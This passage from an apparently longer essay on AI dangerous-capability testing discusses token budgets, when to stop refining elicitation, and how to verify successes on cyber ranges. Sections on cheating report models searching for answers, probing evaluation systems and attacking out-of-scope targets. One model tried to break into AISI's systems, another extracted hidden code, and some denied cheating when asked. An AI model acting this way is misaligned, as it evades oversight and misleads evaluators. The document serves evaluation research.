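Irregular has proposed judging the economics of an attack by its cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If attempts are independent, the cost per success is also what an attacker should expect to pay to succeed once. With a very small token cap, almost every run fails and the cost per success is high. It falls as the cap rises and more runs succeed. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI suggests looking for the cap with the lowest cost per success, so that evaluators avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

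This cap gives the lowest cost per success, but the model may be capable of much more at a higher one. Suppose a run of 50 million tokens costs $10, about AISI's average at that limit, and cost is proportional to tokens, so a run of 2 million costs 40 cents. If the long runs succeed 30% of the time and the short ones 5%, each success costs about $33 with long runs and $8 with short ones. An attacker who can retry freely would do better with short runs, but one who expects defenders to react to the first failure would do better to pay for a long run and its 30% chance of success. Evaluators who tested only at this cap would underestimate what the second attacker could do.

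Evaluators cannot use cost per success to set the budget for a model that keeps failing, because the figure is undefined when there are no successes. They would have to calculate it for another model that can do the task.

### What the Zero Energy runs cost

AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, makes it possible to calculate the cost per success for a full network takeover. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Because both models succeeded in every completed run, the cost per success is the average cost of a run.

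These sums are small compared with the cost of preparing the test. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and worked with the security company SpecterOps. A hundred runs at GPT-6 Astra's median price would cost about $43,000. When a range takes this much work to build, evaluators gain little by cutting runs short to save tokens.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, the control model. It was a weaker comparison model, not a positive control, and the budget that was enough for the Astra models may have been too small for it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally needed fewer tokens for the hacking tasks they could solve, so a weaker model may need a larger budget for the same task.

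Suppose evaluators had used the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to set a limit of 30 hours, almost twice that model's median time. The limit would have turned most of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures, because at least six of them took 42.6 hours or more. Evaluators who use a stronger model to set the budget should therefore allow a generous margin.

Sol's failures are also weak evidence of how well it can hack other targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once. It also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. However, Irregular found that it had clear limitations against hardened targets, which fits its failure on Zero Energy.

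### When models leave the budget unspent

A large cap has no effect if runs end long before reaching it. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In the condition with feedback, 86% of the failed runs on FrontierMath and 99% of those on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, and the rest ran out of tokens. A flat curve can therefore mean that most runs had already ended, rather than that the models kept working without making progress.

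*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators don't accept a model's decision to stop. It uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that each require a model to turn a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a working exploit. The score counts up to 16 verified capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. Two models with publicly available weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had up to 2,000 turns per run.

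When the researchers let the models choose when to stop, DeepSeek stopped with turns left over in 96.7% of its runs and MiMo in 92.7%. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to continue each time they stopped. DeepSeek's average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. The requests to continue may not explain the whole difference, because in these runs the model's earlier work was also summarised when its memory filled up. But within individual runs, the researchers saw new capabilities appear after the model had first stopped, so it had stopped too early.

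A model's statement that something is impossible is also weak evidence. In the cases Kang and colleagues compared, DeepSeek achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had judged impossible earlier in the same run, and MiMo achieved 13.7%.

Gains shrink as a run continues. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop, which counted toward the turn budget but did not advance the exploit. Evaluators who count turns could therefore record a budget as fully used when the model had declined to continue for much of it.

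Models can also misjudge a budget in the other direction. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to find a cheap way of processing millions of product listings or documents. The task did not test a dangerous capability. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, but many still managed it badly. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the cap, and eight of those had not produced the required output. Another agent mistook the first 49 lines of a file for the whole file and declared the job finished with about 4.95 million tokens left.

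The researchers then repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token cap, this time without it. On a task to detect AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol improved only slightly and still scored about half as high as when it answered each item directly. Running out of tokens explained Claude Opus 5's poor result but not GPT-5.6 Sol's.

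A declared budget should include a rule for runs that end early. Suppose evaluators declare 100 runs of 50 million tokens each, and the model gives up after an average of 5 million. After all 100 runs they have used only a tenth of the tokens, so they do not yet have a negative result. Since an attacker can easily ask a model to continue, the evaluators could decide in advance how many times to do the same, and count a run as complete only if the model makes no progress after the last request. The report should give both the token cap and the number of tokens used.

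### Three ways to choose the size

Evaluators can set the budget to match the resources of the attackers they are worried about, raise it until performance stops improving, or use the budget they have and report the limit.

Setting the budget to match the attacker's resources ties it directly to the danger. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares labour and skills, and requires the testers to be more capable than the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors would outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists likely to misuse a model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. They could not match the whole open-source community, which may later publish better elicitation methods. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers. Testers would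 also struggle to exceed the capabilities of a state with a large budget.

Evaluators should make their runs at least as large as the attacker's and make many more of them. If they make only 14, like the attacker in the network example, they have a 49% chance of seeing no success from a model at the danger threshold. Both the threshold and the evaluators' budget have to be recalculated as tokens become cheaper, because the attacker can buy more runs. For example, an attacker with $5,000 could buy 11 runs at GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, or 29 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the threshold is set where the attacker has an even chance of at least one success, it would be a success rate of 6.1% per run for 11 runs and 2.4% for 29.

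If testers raise the budget until performance levels off, they don't have to guess how much an attacker could spend. This is useful when the attacker might be a state or when the model might act on its own. But it is expensive, since three doublings raise a cap of 50 million tokens to 400 million, and performance on hacking tasks may still be improving at that point. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget grows.

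Evaluators can most easily set the budget by what they can afford, and sometimes they have no other option. AISI disclosed the token limit in its tests of Mythos Preview. If likely attackers can afford much larger runs, a test with no successes is inconclusive about what those attackers could do with the model, even if the evaluators report the limit carefully.

The three approaches can set different parts of the same budget. For a range like Zero Energy, evaluators might allow each run up to 100 hours and $1,000, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's medians. They might raise those limits if likely attackers could afford more or if partial progress was still rising at the cap. The 1% standard requires 100 runs, so at $1,000 each they would spend at most $100,000 on the model.

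If they had only $20,000, they could make 20 runs of that size or 100 runs capped at $200 each. Twenty failures would lower the probability of danger from 50% to 28%, far short of the standard, so the evaluators would have to call the result inconclusive. A hundred failures at $200 would look much more convincing, but most of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost more than $400.

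## Deciding when to stop improving the elicitation method

A poor elicitation method weakens the evidence from failed runs, just as a small token cap does. If a badly worded prompt cuts every model's success rate to a tenth of what it could be, evaluators in the network example would need about 1,020 failed runs instead of about 100. If the prompt makes every model refuse, no number of failed runs would be enough.

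Evaluators therefore pause between batches of runs to revise the prompts, the tools and any further training. They can't specify these revisions in advance, because each one responds to failures nobody has seen yet. But they can decide in advance which tasks to practise on, how to sort failures, how much staff time to spend and what must be true before they stop. Software testers use rules of this kind. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of ending a test when it reaches fewer than 10 new branches of a program's code per 15 minutes, which a tester can do without knowing in advance which branches the test will reach.

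### METR's 2024 procedure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that include an early written rule for ending elicitation. Evaluators divide their tasks into practice tasks, which they may use freely while improving the method, and test tasks, which they save for the final measurement. They first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffolding available. Then they run the practice tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds.

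| Kind of failure | Example | On practice tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or gives up with most of its tokens left | Fix all of them | Fix all of them |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try in good faith to fix them | Leave them |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the most important ones | Leave them, or treat them as spurious |

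The line between the kinds of failure matters because it determines which ones evaluators have to fix. METR counts a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. Always underestimating the difficulty of a task would qualify, but guessing sometimes too high and sometimes too low would not.

Evaluators stop working on the practice tasks when they have dealt with every spurious failure and met one of two further conditions. Either they have addressed all the major types of failure, or they have addressed the five most important causes and new types keep appearing. The second condition limits the work, but it lets evaluators stop while more work would probably still help. A report should therefore state which condition ended the work, since a negative result is weaker evidence if new types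 of failure were still appearing.

When a test task fails for a spurious reason, METR allows evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success makes sense for a short task with a single obstacle. It is too generous for a 32-step network takeover, because a model that refuses at step 5 has not shown that it could complete the 27 steps that follow. In that case, evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task.

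An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts and check that the rules allowed the evaluators to leave each remaining failure unfixed. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model, and suggests checking it further with a "password-locked" model, which performs below its full ability unless the prompt contains a password.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. METR accepts that another team might still try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. It proposes checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve on the result.

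METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. It estimated that a small, experienced team could do this amount of elicitation within a month. It also warned that the procedure could overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly classed real failures as spurious, or underestimate them if a fixable limitation never showed up as a recognisable failure.

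### What later guidance adds

AISI has since standardised how its own teams run elicitation experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist, under which researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the development of the method. They report both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The checklist also includes finding and fixing "egregious failures" and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. This last step is the closest the summary comes to a stopping condition, and it depends on which techniques researchers know about.

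In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It divides the test items into three sets that do not overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour by hand on two to five items. They tune the method on 70–80% of the items and save the remaining 20–30% for the reported result, without looking at them during tuning. *Best Practice* describes tuning on the reported items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items in each set usually matters more.

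The Network also wants a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings that evaluators tried and dropped. Without this record, readers cannot judge how hard the evaluators tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities does not describe the elicitation, it is really a claim about one testing configuration.

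These documents extend METR's procedure but do not replace its stopping rule. The Network explains how to separate and record the tuning but does not specify when to stop. Its guidance also leaves out tests of agents, such as network takeovers, although the Network says many of the same practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to METR's protocol, among other sources, for the extra problems that agents raise.

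### When evaluators run out of time

Access to OpenAI's o1-preview ended before METR had finished its elicitation. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received the model on 3 September 2024, after getting an earlier version in late August, and tested it until 9 September. With basic scaffolding, the model struggled to use its tools and did worse than public models. METR then adapted the scaffolding, partly by having o1-preview advise other models and by choosing among several options at each step. The resulting agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in METR's tests. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so evaluators cannot assume that a method developed for one model will suit the next.

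METR said that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, even though the model's score was level with a public model's. The model reasoned and planned well, and a small amount of work on the scaffolding had raised its score substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR judged that only a small proportion reflected fundamental limitations. Under METR's own guidelines, the practice stage had not ended, and the score was a lower bound.

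The model also changed while OpenAI was testing it. With 12 attempts per task, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 2.5% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 7.3%. A decision to stop improving the method for one version may therefore be wrong for a later one, so evaluators should at least repeat the practice tasks on the later version.

Evaluators now sometimes have more time and better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, during a four-week assessment. Reading that reasoning makes it easier to tell whether a model failed because it misunderstood the task or because it lacked the skill.

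But better access did not give a clear result when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) measured software tasks by how long a human would take, and was estimating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

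METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which makes cheating partly an elicitation problem. A run where the model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Evaluators can rewrite the instructions, close the loophole and run those tasks again. Until they do, more runs of the old setup will mostly add results they cannot interpret.

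### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

METR's rule requires evaluators to judge whether new types of failure are still appearing. The Good-Turing estimate turns that judgement into a number:

chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ runs reviewed

Suppose evaluators review 40 runs and find six kinds of fixable failure that each occurred only once, in six different runs. The estimated chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is 6/40, or 15%. If any one of the 40 runs had come last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in none of the other 39. That is true of six runs. Failures that occurred in many runs do not affect the estimate, because evaluators would already have seen them in an earlier run.

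The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes during the Second World War. Turing wanted to know the chance that a message used a three-letter key the codebreakers had already seen. In the book's simulation of 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

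Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares it to a wildlife survey in which each input is an animal and the program's behaviour on that input is its species. If a tester has found no bugs, the next input can trigger one only by producing behaviour not seen before, so the chance of new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. The tester can stop once this limit is low enough, or estimate how many more inputs that would take.

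Evaluators can use the estimate in the same way. The average number of runs needed to find a new kind of failure is 1 divided by the estimate, which is about seven runs at 15% and 20 at 5%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $2,900 and $8,600, excluding the cost of paying people to read the transcripts. Evaluators could commit in advance to stop revising the method when a batch of 40 practice runs gives an estimate of 5% or less, which allows at most two one-off failures.

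Evaluators have to define a "kind" of failure before they start counting. If refusing to scan a network and refusing to crack a password are separate kinds, there will be more one-off failures than if both count as refusals. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this effect with criteria for judging text. When the categories were very fine, nearly every item formed its own category, and the estimated chance of finding a new one stayed close to 100%. Evaluators using such fine categories would never stop, while those using very broad ones could stop almost immediately.

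A single run can also reveal several new kinds of failure, which makes the simple formula's estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the first test of a program reaches 23 new pieces of code, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 23. They instead count the runs that contain any one-off items. If the six one-off failures in the 40-run example had occurred in only four runs, the estimate would be 4/40, or 10%. On real software, they found that a tester using the simple formula would waste seven times as much time before stopping as one using theirs.

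Forty runs provide only a rough estimate. If kinds of failure that evaluators have not yet seen affect 7% of runs in total, a batch of 40 will miss all of them about 5% of the time. Evaluators who want an upper limit instead of a best guess can use the method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). Its limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure stays valid however often they check it, and the method allows for several kinds of failure in one session.

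A low estimate is also no help if evaluators have not fixed the failures they already know about. If a model refuses at the first step in all 40 runs, no kind of failure appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Evaluators should therefore require both a low estimate and METR's condition that no known spurious failure remains. Even then, they cannot tell from the estimate whether a better method would overcome a real failure, or whether the model is deliberately failing in familiar ways.

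### Why revisions distort the estimate

The Good-Turing formula assumes that every run is a random draw from the same set of possibilities. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Böhme (2018) ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the formula's estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued.

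Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when the search adapts, because the fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it learns. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level of risk. The researchers developed new estimates that allow for this bias.

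Researchers are also testing a rule for stopping only after the effect of adaptation has faded. Testers would trust the estimates of what remains undiscovered once the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. If all items are equally likely, the unseen items cannot then outnumber those seen once. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments to check whether the rule works on realistic programs, where some items are much rarer than others.

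Evaluators change the search more drastically than a fuzzer does, because they revise the elicitation method in response to what they find. Suppose a model keeps refusing at step 3 of a network takeover. The evaluators fix the refusals, and the model now reaches step 20, where it misuses a tool it had never needed before. That failure could not have appeared in the earlier runs, so an estimate based on them doesn't account for it. If evaluators pool runs from before and after the fix, the estimate will be too low, because the old refusals add to the number of runs without adding failures seen only once.

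Testers can keep the estimate current by leaving the method unchanged within each batch and restarting the count after every revision. If six of 40 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 15%, so they fix those failures and run another 40. If the new batch has only a single one-off failure, the estimate for the revised method is 2.5%. They can then fix that failure and stop, provided the fix is small. A large change, such as new scaffolding, requires another batch.

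This can be expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, each batch of 40 runs would cost about $6,700, and someone would have to review all 40, each many hours long. Evaluators can practise on cheaper ranges and use another model to sort the failures, but the Network advises checking automated sorting against human labels on a representative sample.

### Choosing among methods without inflating the score

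By the end of the practice stage, evaluators may have tried dozens of combinations of prompts and tools. The best score from those trials will probably overstate that method's true success rate. Suppose 20 methods each have a true success rate of 30%, and evaluators score each one on 40 tasks. If luck affects each method independently, the best of the 20 will score about 44% on average. That method scored highest by luck, so it would probably score closer to 30% on new tasks.

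The distortion is worse when successes are rare. In the network example, suppose evaluators try 20 methods with 10 runs each on an acceptable model, and every method has a true success rate of 0.5%. There is a 63% chance that at least one method will succeed at least once. That method will appear to have a success rate of at least 10%, twice the danger threshold. In 100 new runs, it will most likely not succeed at all.

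Choosing among methods inflates the estimated success rate. To correct for this, evaluators fix the method, run it on reserved tasks that played no part in the choice, and report that result as the success rate. They should still report any success they have verified from the practice stage, because choosing among methods does not invalidate it.

Evaluators can also discard the best method during selection. A method that raises a dangerous model's success rate to 5% will fail 10 runs in a row 60% of the time, and it will then look no better than a useless one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing methods on practice tasks that models solve fairly often, or by comparing how many steps of the takeover each method completes.

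The method may also fit the practice tasks so closely that it works badly on other tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks as a possible sign of this. It suggests also testing an agent less closely adapted to the practice tasks, to see whether the tuning has lowered the final score. This check is especially important in a dangerous capability test, where an over-specialised method could lead evaluators to conclude that a model lacks a capability it has.

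Reserving tasks is harder when a single range takes months to build. New runs on the same range remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a prompt tuned to that range's layout. Evaluators could instead develop the method on older ranges, such as The Last Ones, and save a new one for the final test. If they revise the method after a disappointing result and try again, the new range has become a practice task, and they need another unseen range to measure the success rate.

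## After a first success: checking it, then stopping or continuing

When a run appears to succeed, the scoring program has usually recorded only one fact, such as that the right string of characters arrived. Evaluators still have to find out how the model produced that result. Even rare scoring errors matter in a long test. If the scorer wrongly credits 1% of failed runs, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 runs. These errors also make each recorded success weaker evidence. In the network example, the likelihood ratio for a recorded success falls from 10 to about 4, because two-thirds of an acceptable model's recorded successes are false.

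### Checking that a success is real

Evaluators can start by confirming the result without the scorer. In the network example, they would inspect the machine the model was supposed to capture and check the range's logs for signs that the model controlled it. They should also run the scorer on an attempt that does nothing, which it should mark as a failure.

A model may succeed because its training data contained the solution. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of browser exploitation tasks that Kang and colleagues used, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which a leaked solution cannot explain. Evaluators without newer tasks can search the transcript for passages that match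 a published solution word for word, or for a correct answer that follows reasoning that shows little understanding of the problem. A surprisingly high score is a reason to look for a leak but does not prove that there was one.

The risk of a lucky guess depends on how many answers are plausible and how many the model may submit. A model is very unlikely to guess a long random string, but if there are 1,000 possible answers and it may submit 999 different ones, it will almost certainly find the right one. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Whether that feedback is unfair help depends on the threat. An attacker inside a network can see whether an exploit worked, while someone following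 laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out whether they succeeded.

Evaluators can also accidentally help the model by leaving a hint in the prompt, repairing something mid-run or giving it too much initial access, as on Zero Energy. They can then either narrow the claim to match what happened or rerun the test from the intended starting point.

### Shortcuts outside the rules

The most common reason to reject a success may be that the model broke the rules of the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tasks, in which a model has to find a "flag", a string hidden in a simulated system. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Common methods were searching the internet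 for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

AISI analysed five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating from AISI's chart. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. An automated monitor found these attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

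Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to check a success. When AISI asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI reads the transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a success achieved by cheating, though it expects its methods may work less well on more capable models.

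An attempt to cheat does not always produce a success, so an evaluator cannot use AISI's rates to work out how many recorded successes to distrust. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured that share directly. The study, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the recorded successes involved cheating. The average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% after the audit, and for some models cheating had inflated the rate as much as fivefold. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by the American standards institute NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

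Anti-cheating prompts helped but did not eliminate cheating. The strictest one listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still recorded successes by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Kouremetis also found that four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. Evaluators therefore need to read the transcript of every success, even when the instructions forbid cheating.

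A forbidden shortcut can still reveal a dangerous ability. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and it set off a security alert. If it had obtained the flag that way, it would have shown that it could break into a real, defended system, but not that it could solve the task. Evaluators should not count such a run as a success on the task, and should report the break-in separately.

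Evaluators should avoid rejecting real successes. A developer that wants to release a model has a motive to dismiss its successes. A rule written before the test can limit this by requiring that any rejection be backed by specific evidence from the transcript or code and reviewed by someone who does not work for the developer. If a success fails the check, the evaluators fix the fault and repeat the run instead of recording a failure.

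### When to require a second success

Some evaluators require a model to succeed twice before they credit it with a capability. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, count a task as solved only if at least two independent runs solve it, to rule out flukes. This rule does little harm when success is common, but it can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous model that succeeds only rarely.

| Runs | Successes required | Chance of missing a model with a 5% rate | Chance of flagging a model with a 0.5% rate |
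|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 10% |
| 20 | 2 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 100 | 2 | 4% | 9% |

With 20 runs, requiring a second success doubles the chance of missing a model at the danger threshold. With 100 runs, the chance rises by fewer percentage points, but the evaluators would need 142 runs to bring it back down to 0.6%. Requiring a second success also means they flag far fewer models at the acceptable rate, which helps with the rate claim. But ignoring a verified success gives the wrong answer to the possibility claim.

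Requiring a second success also protects only against random faults. If the scorer wrongly credits 1% of failures, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the chance that a model with no ability passes a 100-run test from 63% to 26%. But if the scorer has a loophole that the model can find every time, or the solution was in the training data, the second run will repeat the error of the first. For the second success to be a real check, evaluators should change the flag, the passwords and, where they can, the network layout.

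Reading the transcript is usually a better safeguard than requiring a second success. If the transcript shows the model finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving from machine to machine, luck is not a plausible explanation, and one success is enough to show that the model can do the task. A second success is worth requiring when the record is inconclusive, for instance because the answer was short enough to guess, another model did the grading or part of the log is missing. If the model does not succeed again, the report should still mention the first success, because failing to repeat a verified success does not make it a negative result.

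### How stopping at the first success inflates the rate

If evaluators stop as soon as they have verified a success, on run N, and report a success rate of 1/N, they will overestimate the true rate on average. A model with a true rate of 5% needs an average of 20 runs to succeed, but the reported rate averages 15.8%.

The first success comes on run n if the first n − 1 runs fail and the next one succeeds:

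P(N = n) = (1 − p)^(n−1) × p

To find the average estimate, multiply each possible value of 1/n by its probability and add the results:

average of 1/N = p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = p × (−ln p) ÷ (1 − p)

The last step uses the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … = −ln(1 − x), with x = 1 − p. At p = 0.05, the average is 0.05 × 2.996 ÷ 0.95, or 0.158.

Most of the excess comes from tests that succeed early. One test in 20 succeeds on run 1 and gives an estimate of 100%, which alone adds 5 points to the average. A test that takes 60 runs instead of 20 gives an estimate only 3.3 points lower, so late successes cannot balance early ones. For a model at the acceptable rate of 0.5%, the average estimate is 2.7%, more than five times the true rate.

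Take a test that stops with a first success on run 8. The estimate is 1/8, or 12.5%, well over the danger threshold. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which a success by run 8 would have only a 5% chance:

1 − (1 − p)^8 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/8) = 0.64%

The result proves that the model can take over the network, but not whether its success rate is above or below 5%, because a first success on run 8 is only about twice as probable at a rate of 5% as at 2%. The result favours the dangerous rate over the acceptable one with a likelihood ratio of 7.2. If those were the only two possibilities, it would raise the probability of danger from 50% to 88%.

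A test that stops at the first success can give a 95% confidence lower bound of no more than 5% on the success rate, and it reaches 5% only if the success comes on run 1. To show that the rate is at least 5% without relying on a success on run 1, evaluators have to plan for more successes. If they decide beforehand to stop at the third success, for example, it must come by run 16.

### Haldane's correction

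The biologist J. B. S. Haldane solved the estimation problem in 1945. If a count stops at success number r, on run N, the unbiased estimate is:

estimated rate = (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

If a test stops at its r-th success, on run N, the success rate can be estimated as (r − 1)/(N − 1). Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that this estimate equals the true rate on average. The formula leaves out the final run because that run is always a success, and counting it would bias the estimate upward.

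The proof is short. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. Success number r comes on run n with probability:

P(N = n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r)

Since C(n − 1, r − 1) × (r − 1)/(n − 1) = C(n − 2, r − 2), multiplying this probability by the estimate gives:

p × [C(n − 2, r − 2) × p^(r−1) × (1 − p)^(n−r)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that success number r − 1 comes on run n − 1. These probabilities sum to 1 over all possible n, which leaves p.

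The formula works only when r is at least 2. If a test stops at the first success, the only estimate that is correct on average (unbiased) is 100% if run 1 succeeded and 0% otherwise, which is useless for any single test. The table shows how the simple estimate, r/N, improves as evaluators wait for more successes from a model with a 5% success rate. The costs are based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run on Zero Energy.

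| Stop at success number | Average of r/N | Average of Haldane's estimate | Average number of runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | – | 20 | $3,400 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 5% | 40 | $6,700 |
| 5 | 6.2% | 5% | 100 | $16,800 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 5% | 200 | $33,600 |

If the fifth success comes on run 80, the simple estimate is 5/80, or 6.3%, and Haldane's unbiased estimate is 4/79, or 5.1%. Haldane's estimate is still uncertain even after ten successes, when his approximate variance formula gives a typical error of about a third of the estimate.

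Waiting for a set number of successes also works well when nobody knows the success rate beforehand. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, gives the example of counting 1,000 blood cells. If a type makes up 20% of them, the error is 1.3 percentage points, more precise than many purposes need. If it makes up 1%, the error is 0.31 points, and the count cannot reliably distinguish 1% from 2%. Counting until a set number of cells of that type appear keeps the error roughly proportional to the rate. According to Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, if the set number is at least three, this method can, under certain conditions, guarantee a chosen level of confidence that the true rate lies within a given factor of the estimate, however low the rate is. However, the test has no maximum length, and a model with a 0.5%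 success rate needs 1,000 runs on average to succeed five times.

### The dispute over clinical trials

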